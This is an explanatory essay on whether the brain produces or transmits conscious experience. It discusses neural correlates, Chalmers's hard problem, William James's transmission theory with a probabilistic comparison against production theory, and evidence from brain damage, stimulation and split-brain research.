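# Does the brain produce experience or tune into it? The limits of explaining consciousness through neurophysiology

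## The question and the terms it needs

When a person looks at a red cup, light from the cup falls on the retina, the retina sends signals down the optic nerve, and cells in the visual parts of the brain respond to the cup's colour, edges and position. The person can then name the cup, reach for it or remember it later. The red also looks a certain way to the person, so there is something it is like to see it. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this *experience*, or *phenomenal consciousness*, and the terms also cover pains, smells, moods and trains of thought. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase "what it is like" famous in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. As Mahajan (2026) explains in *The Search for Consciousness*, a neuroscientist can time the bat's sonar pulses and map the circuits that process the echoes without learning how the world seems to the bat.

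Most neuroscientists think that the brain produces experience. Some philosophers and scientists think that the brain only filters or transmits experience that does not originate in it. Others think that brain science can explain how experience is organised but not why it exists. These positions are hard to compare without separating three questions about the cup.

Seeing a red cup raises three questions. The first is which brain activity goes with the experience, which experiments would answer with a list of cells, regions or rhythms. The second is why the experience has this character and not another. Red looks closer to orange than to blue, and the cup appears to the left of the spoon and nearer than the wall. Relations like these make up the *structure of experience*. The third is why there is any experience at all, whatever its structure. The fact that there is some is the *existence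 of experience*. Researchers might know exactly which cells fire whenever someone sees red and still not know why that firing goes with red instead of green, or why it goes with any experience.

### Neural correlates

In 1990 the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch urged their colleagues to look for the *neural correlates* of consciousness. A neural correlate is the least brain activity that is enough for a given experience to occur. The philosopher David Chalmers showed in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000) that defining the term precisely takes some care.

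The definition uses "enough" rather than "necessary" because two different systems in the brain might each suffice for pain, and then neither would be necessary for it. It uses "least" because the whole brain is enough for any experience a person has, which isn't informative. The definition also needs a proviso, since almost no one thinks that a piece of visual cortex in a jar, in the right state, would see a cup. So Chalmers defined the correlate as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient *under certain conditions* for the matching states of consciousness. The conditions he proposed are a normally working brain, with unusual stimuli and mild electrical stimulation allowed but surgery and injury excluded.

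Consciousness can mean a state of the whole person, such as being awake, or one of the contents that a waking or dreaming person can have, such as seeing a red cup. Chalmers thought it plausible that the state depends on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and its exchange of signals with the cortex, while the contents depend on the cortex itself. Most research concerns contents, and most of that concerns sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* also concentrates on vision, because the experimental work there is the most detailed.

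Classic experiments by the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and colleagues illustrate how the search works. In everyday life the retina, the early visual cortex and the later visual areas all track the cup, so nobody can tell which of them matters for seeing it. Logothetis's group separated them by showing a monkey a different image in each eye, for instance horizontal stripes in one and vertical stripes in the other. People in this situation see the two images alternately, and the monkey, which had learned to press a bar for each image, behaved as if it did too. In the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, many "vertical" cells kept firing while the monkey signalled that it saw horizontal stripes. In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, nearly all the active cells matched the image the monkey signalled and switched when it switched.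 This evidence makes the later area a far better candidate for the correlate than the earlier one, although, as Chalmers noted, the real correlate may lie further along still.

With human volunteers, researchers usually show the same barely visible stimulus many times, sort the trials into "seen" and "unseen", and compare the brain activity. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), a review of recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, describes two problems with this method. Volunteers who see the stimulus were often more alert or attentive just beforehand, so some of the difference between the trials comes from that earlier state. They also have to report what they saw, and planning the report adds brain activity of its own. Some laboratories now drop the report and infer from eye movements whether the volunteer saw the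 stimulus. After about thirty years of this work, researchers still disagree about whether the neural correlates of consciousness include the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead.

The P3b, a brain wave at the centre of this trouble, is a slow positive shift in the electrical signal at the scalp that tends to be larger when people notice a stimulus. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes it as a proposed signature of conscious access, and an earlier wave over the sensory regions as the proposed marker of experience itself. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* instead interprets the P3b mainly as a sign that the stimulus matters to the volunteer's task, partly on the basis of an experiment by Schröder and colleagues. They found that the P3b was linked to feeling a touch when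 the task was to detect it, but not when volunteers had to match touches with pictures, which made the absence of a touch matter as much as its presence.

Here both camps accept the wave but disagree about what it correlates with. They need the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and *access consciousness*. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) describes this informally as the difference between what consciousness feels like and what it does. A person has access to the red of the cup when the information is available for talking, reasoning and acting. A correlate of access may also be a correlate of experience, but someone has to show that it is.

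The dispute has recently extended to whether experience is continuous. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts write that the science of consciousness "appears to have hit a snag". They note that others blame shifting definitions, coarse instruments, or the inability of an objective science to get at something that only the person who has it can reach. Fallon and Pitts instead question the assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious contents. They suspect that it is more like ragtime, with gaps and uneven rhythms. There is some independent reason to take this seriously. *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* describes how two events separated by the same short interval can seem simultaneous on one occasion and successive on another, depending on whether they fall into one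 perceptual "frame" or two. If Fallon and Pitts are right, researchers who look for brain activity that tracks the stream moment by moment are looking for the correlate of something that people do not have.

### The easy problems and the hard problem

Suppose that researchers settle all this and agree on the correlate of seeing red. Chalmers argued in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) that the most puzzling question would still be open. He first set aside the "easy" problems of consciousness, which include explaining how a creature tells stimuli apart and reacts to them, integrates information, directs its attention and reports its own states, and how being awake differs from being asleep. They are easy only in a relative sense, since Chalmers guessed that working out the details would take a century or two. He called them easy because each concerns something a system *does*,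 which can be explained by finding the mechanism responsible.

The *hard problem* is the question of why brain activity comes with experience at all. Chalmers illustrates it with a comparison to genetics. Biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. A critic who accepted this but complained that nobody had explained how DNA is a *gene* would have misunderstood the word, because being a gene just means storing and passing on hereditary information. On Chalmers's view, a critic who accepts a full account of how the brain detects, sorts and reports red makes no such mistake in complaining that nobody has explained why the person experiences it.

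Chalmers cites Koch as a scientist who saw this difference clearly. In a 1992 interview, Koch proposed setting aside subjective feelings, which might have no scientific solution, and studying "visual awareness" instead. He meant what a person shows by looking at a cappuccino, saying that it is a cup with liquid in it, and reaching out to take it. Koch and Crick were then suggesting that rhythmic firing at about 40 cycles a second was the correlate of consciousness, perhaps because it binds an object's colour and shape together. Chalmers replied that such a theory might well explain the binding but would leave open why binding comes with experience. Cleeremans and colleagues report that the 40-cycle hypothesis has since failed on the evidence, but Chalmers meant his question to apply to any successor.

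Chalmers was more hopeful about explaining the structure of experience. The colours that people see vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. So a scientist who knew only how the visual system processes light could work out much about how colour experiences relate to one another. Chalmers thinks this strategy explains some facts about the structure of experience but takes its existence for granted.

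Not everyone accepts that there is a hard problem. *Illusionism* is the view that experience seems to have special inner qualities but has none, so we need to explain why it seems to have them. The hard problem on its own also does not favour the idea that experience comes from outside the brain. Chalmers himself holds that experience depends on physical processes, through basic laws that physics does not contain.

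### Subject and object

When the red cup on the table appears, it appears *to* someone. Philosophers call the thing that appears the *object pole* of the experience, and the one to whom it appears the *subject pole*. Neuroscientists make a related distinction. For Cleeremans and colleagues, consciousness in the sense that most experiments address is always consciousness *of* something, though they mention a debate about whether some states have no content. They separately treat the experience of being a self, which includes having a first-person perspective. Research has focused heavily on perception, most likely because perception is easier to manipulate in a laboratory, so most of what neuroscientists know about correlates concerns the object pole.

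The subject pole is also hard to study because, as Mahajan points out, nobody can step outside their own consciousness to observe it, since stepping outside would be one more experience. What neuroscientists know about brains also comes through experience, because somebody has to see the scans and recordings. This makes experience first in the *order of knowing*, meaning that knowing anything has to start from it. Whether it is also first in the *order of being*, meaning that other things depend on it to exist, is a separate question. We can learn about a thing through something it does not depend on, as a doctor learns of a fever from a thermometer.

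### Four answers

According to the *production theory*, brain activity generates experience, as a kettle generates steam. People often word the question in a way that assumes this theory. For example, Whittenberger (2026) asks in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One* how the brain gives rise to or produces consciousness.

According to the *transmission theory*, the brain admits, filters or shapes experience that does not originate in it. "Filter", "receiver" and "reducing valve" are names for versions of this idea. Its best-known defender is the psychologist William James, who distinguished between producing, releasing and transmitting as functions a brain might have.

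*Identity theory* holds that an experience *is* a brain process, as lightning is an electrical discharge, so nothing is produced or transmitted. If the theory is true, experiences and brain processes should correlate, but a correlation does not prove that they are identical. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, therefore distinguishes brain activity that correlates with consciousness from activity that constitutes it. Chalmers lists whether consciousness is reducible to its correlates as a separate question from what those correlates are.

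The remaining answer is that the question wrongly assumes that the object comes before the subject. Someone who asks how a brain makes, relays or amounts to experience starts with an object and tries to get a subject out of it. But a brain, like a cup, is something that appears to a subject.

Two broader labels can each apply to more than one of these answers. *Physicalism* is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical. Identity theorists are physicalists, but production theorists may or may not be. For example, Chalmers writes of physical processes giving rise to experience but calls his own position a kind of dualism. *Idealism* is the view that mind or experience is fundamental and matter depends on it. It fits well with the transmission theory and with the complaint about starting from the object, though neither requires it.

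All four parties accept that experience varies with the state of the brain. It is well established that consciousness in humans and other mammals is closely linked to the cortex and thalamus, and much less to the cerebellum, although the cerebellum has many more neurons. Different regions of the cortex are associated with different contents of experience, such as sight, emotion and the sense of controlling one's actions. Defenders of the transmission theory have no reason to deny any of this, because they compare the brain to a radio, and damaging a radio also changes the music it plays.

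The parties differ over what kind of dependence consciousness has on the brain, and neuroscientists face a smaller version of the same problem about parts of the brain. The brainstem contains systems that keep a person awake. According to Cleeremans and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether those systems are part of the material basis of consciousness or only an enabling condition for it, as a beating heart is for a working brain.

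## What follows from the mind's dependence on the brain

Researchers can agree that the brainstem matters to consciousness and still disagree about whether it helps to make consciousness or only makes it possible. James raised the same difficulty about the brain as a whole in *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898. Many educated people of his time were convinced that there could be no life after death, because thinking is something the brain does and the brain decays at death. James, a physiological psychologist, accepted the physiologists' facts but denied that this conclusion followed.

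### James's argument

James began by asking his listeners to accept for the hour, as if it were beyond doubt, his opponents' premise that "Thought is a function of the brain." Blows to the head abolish memory, poisons change the quality of ideas, and the anatomists of his day were assigning seeing, hearing and speaking to different folds of the cortex.

James then asked what "function" means. Steam is a function of the kettle and light is a function of the electric circuit, and in both cases the object creates the effect. He called this *productive* function, and he agreed that if the brain works this way, the mind must die with it. But physical things can also have a *releasing* function. The trigger of a crossbow only removes the catch that holds the string, which lets the bow spring back to its natural shape. A prism has a *transmissive* function, because it bends and sorts light without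 making any. The keys of an organ also transmit, because they open one pipe after another and let the air out in various ways, but the organ doesn't make the air.

James imagined the material world as a veil over a larger mental reality, with brains as the places where the veil is thin. On this picture, some of that reality comes through, and each brain gives it a particular shape, as the vocal cords shape breath into a personal voice. A great deal gets through when the brain is fully active, and very little does in heavy sleep. At death, the stream that came through the brain vanishes from the natural world, but its source remains. The mind would still vary with the brain, so physiologists would observe the same things.

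James expected his audience to find this fantastic and to think production simpler and more scientific. He replied that in strict science "function" means only *concomitant variation*, where one thing changes when another does. A scientist can record that a person sees things when currents pour through the back of the brain. Saying that the brain makes the seeing, or lets it through, adds a metaphysical hypothesis, and nobody can describe the mechanism in either case. We have some idea of how a kettle makes steam, since water and steam both consist of moving molecules, but none of how moving molecules could make a feeling. James concluded that "for polemic purposes" the two theories are "exactly on a par".

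He quoted at length from a predecessor, the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who argued in *Riddles of the Sphinx* (1891) that matter limits consciousness rather than producing it. The more complex a body is, the more intelligence it lets through. When a man loses consciousness after a brain injury, Schiller thought it was as good an explanation to say that the injury destroyed the mechanism through which consciousness shows itself as to say that it destroyed the seat of consciousness. He thought that some facts suited his theory better, such as the recovery of a lost ability when other parts of the brain take it over. He also argued that if the brain holds consciousness back, we need to explain why people forget rather than why they remember.

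The argument has changed little since. Marshall makes the same argument in *The brain doesn't create consciousness*, comparing the brain to an air conditioner, a tap and a set of window blinds, none of which creates what passes through it. He traces the idea to James, Schiller, the psychical researcher Frederic Myers and the philosopher Henri Bergson. Aldous Huxley later supported a version in which the brain is a "reducing valve".

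### The advantages James claimed for transmission

James thought the transmission theory had an advantage over the production theory because it required fewer miracles. The production theory has consciousness coming into being from nothing in every new brain, whereas the transmission theory holds that it already exists.

The transmission theory simplifies matters less than it seems to. A production theorist can hold, as Chalmers does, that a basic law connects physical processes with experience. One law would then cover every brain, just as one law of gravity covers every falling stone. The transmission theorist also has to explain how one great consciousness becomes many private ones, a problem the production theorist doesn't have. In his notes, James printed a passage in which Gustav Fechner, the founder of the experimental study of sensation, asked why organisms have separate consciousnesses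 when nature connects their bodies just as it connects the parts of a single body. James also described a rival view there, the "mind-dust" theory, which holds that consciousness exists beforehand in scattered particles and brains gather it into minds. It resembles present-day *panpsychism*, the view that even the simplest matter has some experience. Panpsychists face the opposite problem of explaining how small experiences combine.

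Fechner also supplied the next advantage. He held that a certain kind of activity must rise above a *threshold* before any consciousness occurs, and he drew this as a line of waves whose crests stand above the water while their bases join below it. The threshold falls in moments of great lucidity and rises in drowsiness, which James said fitted his notion of an obstruction that grows greater or less. Experiments with barely visible stimuli still depend on the idea of a threshold. But a process that produces something can have a threshold too, as a kettle gives off little steam until the water is hot enough. If brain activity has to reach a certain level before a person sees the cup, one would expect that whether the activity makes the experience or opens the way for it.

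James's remaining evidence was psychical phenomena, which would favour his transmission theory over the production theory if they were real. He believed that some were, including mediums who knew a visitor's private affairs and apparitions of people who were dying far away. He thought that on the production theory such knowledge would have to come through the sense organs, and it is hard to see how it could. On the transmission theory, the knowledge already exists outside the brain, and an unusual lowering of the brain's threshold lets it in.

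More than a century of testing has not confirmed claims about mediums and apparitions. *How Not To Do Survival Research* (Augustine, 2022), by a long-standing critic of research into survival after death, reviews the attempts. In the most common test, someone chooses a secret phrase or lock combination, and mediums try to learn it after the person dies. Myers, whom James named as the leader of the psychical researchers, left a note before he died in 1901, but a medium's version of it bore no resemblance to the original. Augustine lists more than a dozen later participants and reports that only fraudulent mediums and code-breakers have solved such a test. Enthusiasts have claimed that apparitions of the dying occur 440 times more often than chance would predict, but one sympathetic researcher gave the figure no weight, and a later investigator could not corroborate any of the reports.

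These failures don't refute the transmission theory. People might survive death but be unable to communicate, and consciousness might come from outside the brain even if no one survives death. The philosopher Stephen Braude, who has studied the mediums closely, still finds the best cases rich enough that he hesitates to dismiss them. But James offered the phenomena as positive support for the theory, and they no longer provide much.

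He mentioned two more attractions of the theory: it suits idealist philosophy and leaves room for life after death. The first will impress only people who already have reason to be idealists. The second is a reason to hope the theory is true but isn't evidence for it.

### Does the evidence favour production?

James was right that the dependence of thought on the brain does not *logically compel* us to give up the idea of a mind that outlasts the brain. But evidence can favour a theory without compelling us to accept it, and two theories that both lack a mechanism may still lead us to expect different things.

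Concomitant variation is also stronger evidence than James allowed. The philosopher John Stuart Mill treated it as a way of finding causes. We can't remove the moon to see what happens to the tides, but we can observe that the tide is higher when the moon is closer. Augustine and the neuroscientist Yonatan Fishman apply Mill's reasoning to the brain in a chapter that Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022) quotes at length. They add the standards epidemiologists use to decide whether a correlation is causal. The correlation should be consistent, strong and specific, the cause should come before the effect, and a causal link should fit what we already know. They argue that the links between mind and brain meet every standard. For example, damage to one place on the left side of the brain takes away the ability to name tools but not other things.

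This is a good argument that changes in the brain cause changes in the mind, but James had already granted that. The keys of an organ would pass nearly all the same tests, since pressing a key comes before the note and strongly, consistently and specifically affects which note sounds. Only the standard of coherence separates the two theories. The production theory posits brains and experiences, while the transmission theory also posits an unseen source.

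Augustine puts the case more simply, with a thought experiment. Two trays sit on a desk, labelled "minds require brains to exist" and "minds do not require brains to exist", beside a bowl of paper strips. Each strip states one finding, such as that minds mature as brains mature or that injuring the brain injures the mind. He thinks anyone who put each strip in the tray whose label would lead them to expect it more would fill the first tray. The parapsychologist John Palmer objects that people who believe in a separate mind "predict" these findings just as much as materialists do. Augustine answers that one can make any hypothesis predict what its rival predicts by adding assumptions.

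Some invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose researchers are about to find out how a certain kind of brain damage affects an ability. A production theorist gives impairment a probability of 0.95. It isn't 1 because the damaged part might have been inhibiting other parts. A transmission theorist who holds only that the brain somehow stands between us and an outside consciousness has much less basis for a prediction. If the brain is like an organ key, damage may silence something. If it is like coloured glass, a hole may let in more light. Damage may also make no difference, because the consciousness gets through elsewhere. With no reason to prefer any of these outcomes, the theorist gives impairment, improvement and no change a probability of one third each.

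The researchers find impairment. This outcome was 2.85 times as probable under production as under loose transmission (0.95 divided by one third), so it favours production by 2.85 to 1. The ratios for independent findings can be multiplied, so five independent findings of impairment favour production by about 190 to 1 (2.85 to the fifth power). Someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely would now be more than 99 per cent sure of production. Someone who began by thinking transmission a hundred times likelier would now lean slightly towards production, at a little under 2 to 1.

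A transmission theorist can avoid this by specifying that the brain is the kind of transmitter that works worse when damaged. Impairment then has a probability of 0.95 under the amended theory too, so findings of impairment can no longer distinguish it from the production theory.

How much the amendment should count against the transmission theory depends on whether the brain's role could differ from one part to the next. The figure of 190 to 1 assumes that it could, and so treats each finding as independent under the theory. But someone might think that the brain plays a single role throughout, without knowing in advance which one. They could give a probability of one third to each of three versions of the theory, in which damage nearly always impairs, nearly always changes nothing or nearly always improves. "Nearly always" again means 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 split evenly between the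 other two outcomes. The first finding of impairment still favours production by 2.85 to 1. But it also nearly eliminates two of the three versions, and the remaining version gives further impairments the same probability as production does. More findings of impairment can therefore raise the odds to no more than 3 to 1.

| Findings of impairment | Odds for production if each finding is a fresh gamble | Odds for production if the brain has one role throughout |
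|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 to 1 | 2.85 to 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | about 190 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | about 35,000 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

James's theory belongs in the right-hand column, because he gave the brain one role: the barrier drops when the brain is active. So Palmer has a point. Once a transmission theorist has settled on that role, a thousand further cases of brain damage tell no more against the theory than the first few did. The theorist pays once, for having picked the role that fits, and how much to charge is a matter of judgement. (If only one in ten of the conceivable roles would fit, the price is 10 to 1.)

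James's theory is still weaker than the production theory. He chose the brain's role after he knew the facts, and his own images of that role conflict, since breaking the coloured glass should let in more light. His theory also predicts nothing new about damage. To predict the effect of damage to a region nobody has studied, a transmission theorist has to work out what a production theorist would expect and then expect the same. The theory could make up for this disadvantage only by predicting something that production does not, and the psychical phenomena were supposed to provide that.

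### Fishman and Augustine against survival, and Sudduth's difficulty

Fishman and Augustine argue against personal survival after death. They defend the "dependence thesis", that experiences require a functioning brain. In *Are Survivalists Unable to Answer Their Critics?* (2024), an essay published by Internet Infidels, Augustine names findings that would have refuted it, including a replicable positive result from the tests with secret phrases and any trace in the brain of a separate mind acting on it. He thinks the opposite thesis, that minds can exist without brains, would on its own lead us to expect roughly the reverse of what neuroscientists have found.

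The philosopher Michael Sudduth accepts the standard of evidence behind this. In *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate*, Sudduth (2024) says that an observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another when we would expect it more if the first were true. But he doubts that the idea of survival alone leads us to expect anything in particular. On his blog, Cup of Nirvana, he compares it to the idea of an intelligent designer of living things. Whether a designer would have given animals eyes depends on the designer's aims and abilities, and we cannot independently check assumptions about those. Likewise, what a surviving mind would remember, or whether it would talk to mediums, depends on further assumptions that nobody can test separately, and such conjecture can support every side equally well.

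Sudduth aimed this argument at people who argue *for* survival, and he largely sides with Augustine against them. But it also applies to arguments against survival. If the bare survival hypothesis gives no definite probability to what a medium knows, it is hard to see how it gives one to the effects of brain damage. The "one third each" in the example expressed ignorance, and someone who follows Sudduth strictly could refuse to assign any number. Fishman and Augustine need the hypothesis to imply something about the brain before the findings can count against it.

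Augustine replies that the evidence doesn't support the survival hypothesis on its own, and that adding assumptions to make it fit the evidence lowers its probability, since two uncertain claims are less likely to be true together than either is alone. In his example, a hypothesis that is 96 per cent probable falls to 92 per cent when joined to an assumption that is also 96 per cent probable. Joined to an untestable assumption, which he thinks deserves 50 per cent at most, it falls to 48 per cent and is no longer more likely than not. The ceiling of 50 per cent is only a convention, since people can have reasons for or against a claim that they can't test. But the general rule holds, and it also applies to the amended transmission theory. Augustine adds in *Final Reply* (2022) that a hypothesis that makes false predictions will still make them whatever analogy is used to illustrate it.

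The mind's dependence on the brain does less to settle whether the brain produces experience or admits it than the heated exchange suggests. Augustine himself insists that some version of every theory of mind is compatible with the dependence thesis. An idealist who thinks firewood exists only in the mind of God still expects it to burn, and can equally accept that a person's thoughts stop when the thing we call a brain stops. Augustine also cites the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls but thinks they do nothing without a brain, as a light bulb does nothing without a socket.

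A transmission theorist could agree with all of them that no individual mind survives. A tune ends when the organ burns down, even if there is as much air as before. James said we want to keep our particular selves, with all their limits and peculiarities, and on his theory those come from the brain. So convincing evidence that persons end at death would not by itself refute the transmission theory, but it would remove one of its chief attractions.

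Some dualists also accept the evidence. The Brains Blog's *Dualism and the Afterlife* describes a complaint by the philosopher William Hasker, who agrees that the mind's dependence on the brain counts against Descartes's dualism, in which the soul is separate from the body. He denies that it counts against his own *emergent dualism*, in which the brain gives rise to a distinct mind. The post replies that mental functions take place in the brain in a way that leaves no room for any separate mental substance. Findings that the mind varies with the brain cannot settle this argument, which is about what brain activity is.

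### Identity theory and the difference between dependence and equivalence

James offered two choices because he was assuming ordinary dualism, as he acknowledged in a note. On that view, feelings consist of one kind of stuff and physical facts of another, so the brain must either create the mental kind or shape a supply that already exists.

Identity theorists hold that seeing red simply is a process in the brain. They reject the assumption that experience and brain processes are two different things, so they don't have to choose between the brain producing experience and tuning into it. Their view directly implies that the mind depends on the brain, because anything that changes the process changes the experience. They also don't have to explain to James how one kind of stuff turns into another, but they do need a reason to believe that a feeling and a pattern of firing cells, which seem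 so unlike, are the same thing.

James said in the same note that he might later drop the dualist terms, and he did. In 1904, as Gomez-Marin and Arnau recall in *The False Problem of Consciousness*, he wrote that thoughts are made of the same stuff as things. He meant that thoughts and brain processes both come from something more basic, which he called pure experience, not that thoughts are brain processes.

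The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin and the philosopher Juan Arnau think that both identity theorists and production theorists have read too much into the evidence. They separate two claims. *Solidarity* means that consciousness and the brain are linked, so that damage to the brain affects the mind. *Equivalence* means that consciousness contains nothing beyond what is going on in the brain and only expresses it "in a different language". They say that brain damage demonstrates solidarity, but that no data demonstrate equivalence. They borrow two comparisons from Bergson. A coat falls if someone pulls out the nail it hangs on, but the nail doesn't have the shape of the coat. A machine may stop when it loses a single nut, but it doesn't follow that each part of the nut corresponds to a part of the machine.

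The comparisons are a good reply to anyone who infers "consciousness is brain activity" from "no brain, no consciousness", but they fit the detailed evidence less well. We can't learn about a coat's buttons from the nail it hangs on, whereas damage to one small region of the brain can take away the names of tools and leave other names intact. The organ is a better comparison, because a person who watched the keys could write down the tune, even though the keys aren't the music. A detailed correspondence can still count in favour of equivalence, because equivalence rules out something that solidarity allows. If consciousness contains nothing beyond what happens in the brain, no experience can change while the brain stays exactly the same, and one secure exception would refute the claim. Solidarity allows such a change, just as someone could alter Bergson's coat without changing the nail.

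Gomez-Marin and Arnau also argue, again following Bergson, that equivalence contradicts itself on either of two ways of thinking about objects. If objects are only appearances, the brain is one appearance among others, like the cup and the table, and saying that it produces the whole scene amounts to saying that a part is the whole. If objects exist whether or not anyone perceives them, the brain is tied to everything around it, and the experience of a cup depends on the cup and the brain together. Anyone who says that the brain's state is enough on its own is then assuming that one part of the world would stay the same without the rest. Gomez-Marin and Arnau think equivalence seems reasonable only because people switch between the two ways of thinking without noticing.

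Someone who believes that objects exist independently of experience can answer this objection. People see cups in dreams when no cup is there, which suggests that the right brain state is enough for the experience, and that the surroundings matter because they normally cause that state. The brain then produces an experience of the room, not the room itself. Similarly, a map on the wall of a room can show the room, including the wall and the map, without having made any of them. The objection still applies to someone who thinks that the cup and the brain are only appearances and that one of those appearances produces all the others.

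## Brain damage, stimulation and anaesthesia

Surgeons cut or stimulate the brain, and anaesthetists drug it, so they can see how changing the brain affects the person. Accidents and diseases also change the brain, but less precisely. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, argues that anyone who concludes from such cases that the brain generates consciousness has mistaken correlation for causation. But if a patient sees a flash whenever the surgeon switches on a current, and only then, the current is causing the flash. As with the keys of James's organ, that doesn't show that the brain produces the flash, but the details of what changes might still fit a brain that produces experience better than one that receives it.

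### Damage

Some people lose all colour vision after an injury to the cortex, although their eyes are sound. *The Case of the Colorblind Painter* (1987), by the neurologist Oliver Sacks and the ophthalmologist Robert Wasserman, describes a painter who lost his after a car accident. Tomato juice looked black to him. Tests suggested that his visual system still sorted light by wavelength, so the fault seemed to lie further along the pathway. Bitbol (2008) notes in *Is Consciousness primary?* that activity in two areas there, V4 and V8, follows the colours people report more closely than activity in the primary visual cortex does. The painter could still say what colours things ought to be, but he could no longer picture them, and in time his dreams lost their colour too. Colours in dreams don't come from the eyes, so the injury had done more than block a signal from outside.

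Frontotemporal dementia destroys cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, often while the patient is still of working age. Many patients become tactless, reckless or indifferent to their families well before their memory fails. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues looked at 72 patients and found seven who had undergone a dramatic change of self, such as in their politics, religion or style of dress. In six of the seven, the disease had mainly affected the frontal lobe of the hemisphere that does not control language, while in the other it lay elsewhere. Seven is a small number, but the pattern is striking because people usually think of their convictions as part of who they are, more so than their eyesight.

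Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. In the 1960s the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested people who had undergone this operation. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, while in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. When Sperry's group flashed a picture on the left, patients usually said they had seen nothing, yet the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the matching object by touch. Sperry concluded that the operation had left each patient with two separate streams of consciousness.

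Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed this in *Split brain* (2017), after testing two patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Both patients could tell that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. Michael Gazzaniga, who had worked on the original experiments as Sperry's student, replied with colleagues that one hemisphere may pick up cues from the other, for example through small eye movements, and that each hemisphere has some control over both sides of the body. Consistent answers from one body may therefore come from two experiencers who have learned to cooperate.

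If Sperry was right, cutting the connections between the two halves of the brain can turn one experiencer into two. A production theorist would expect this, since each half would go on producing experience. But a transmission theorist can use Fechner's picture of minds as wave crests that join below the waterline, and say that the cut lowered the ridge between two crests until it was underwater. If Pinto is right, both theorists have to explain how a mind stays whole with so little connection left between the halves. The dispute therefore does little to settle the choice between production and transmission, though it matters a good deal for the neural correlates of a unified mind.

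### Stimulation

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on awake patients with epilepsy in Montreal in the 1930s and 1940s. Because the brain has no pain receptors, he could touch the exposed cortex with an electrode and ask patients what they noticed, to avoid removing areas that served language and thought. Earlier scientists who stimulated monkeys' brains could only guess whether the animals felt anything, but Penfield's patients could tell him what they felt, according to *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research.

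Electrodes have since evoked many other experiences. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* lists flashes of light, human voices, warmth, tingling, and feelings of falling or flying. Some patients have felt that the world was unreal, that a part of their body did not belong to them, or that they had left their body. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Shi and colleagues (2020) collected first-person reports from 67 patients after stimulation at 1,537 places in the cortex. The large brain network that a place belonged to was a good predictor of what the patient would report. Stimulating places in the networks for abstract thought and the control of attention was the least likely to produce any reportable change.

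Penfield's most famous patients relived scenes from their past, with the sights and sounds. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that the scene broke off as soon as he stopped stimulating the temporal lobe and returned when he resumed. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, argues that the current may create a mental event instead of replaying a stored recording, and that the patient, in conversation with an interested surgeon, mistakes this event for a memory. Such episodes are also uncommon. In 39 people with Alzheimer's disease who received electrodes deep in the brain, *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* counted 66 flashbacks from 2,054 stimulations, about 3 per cent.

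### Is pain felt in the brainstem?

Pain is rare in these reports. In one series of 4,160 stimulations of the cortex in 164 patients with epilepsy, only 1.4 per cent caused it. The neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron have based a theory on this, most recently in a paper published in *The Neuroscientist* in August 2026. Starr (2026) explains their reasoning in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*. Stimulating the visual areas makes people see lights, and stimulating the auditory areas makes them hear sounds. Scans show many parts of the cortex responding when people are in pain, yet stimulating those parts rarely hurts. So perhaps the cortex processes information about pain, but the feeling of pain arises in the brainstem.

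Devor (2007) had made a similar argument in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, pointing out that seizures which spread widely through the cortex do not cause pain, and that damage to the cortex does not abolish it. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, offered a reason why pain should be special. Recognising a face takes a great deal of computation, whereas the message of pain, fight or flee, is already available at the first connection in the central nervous system. They propose that consciousness began with pain, below the cortex, and that the cortex came much later and gave consciousness richer content.

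Devor and Baron use "phenomenal consciousness" more narrowly than Block does. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, they mean the feeling of existing as an observer, which remains when people close their eyes and block their ears. This is closer to the sense of being the subject of an experience than to what is experienced, such as the redness of a cup. Dolan also reports their other evidence, including a patient who still felt pain despite extensive damage to the supposed pain areas. In rats, a microscopic dose of anaesthetic in one part of the brainstem caused a state much like general anaesthesia. Children with hydranencephaly, who lack most or all of the cortex, may still respond to familiar people and seem to show joy.

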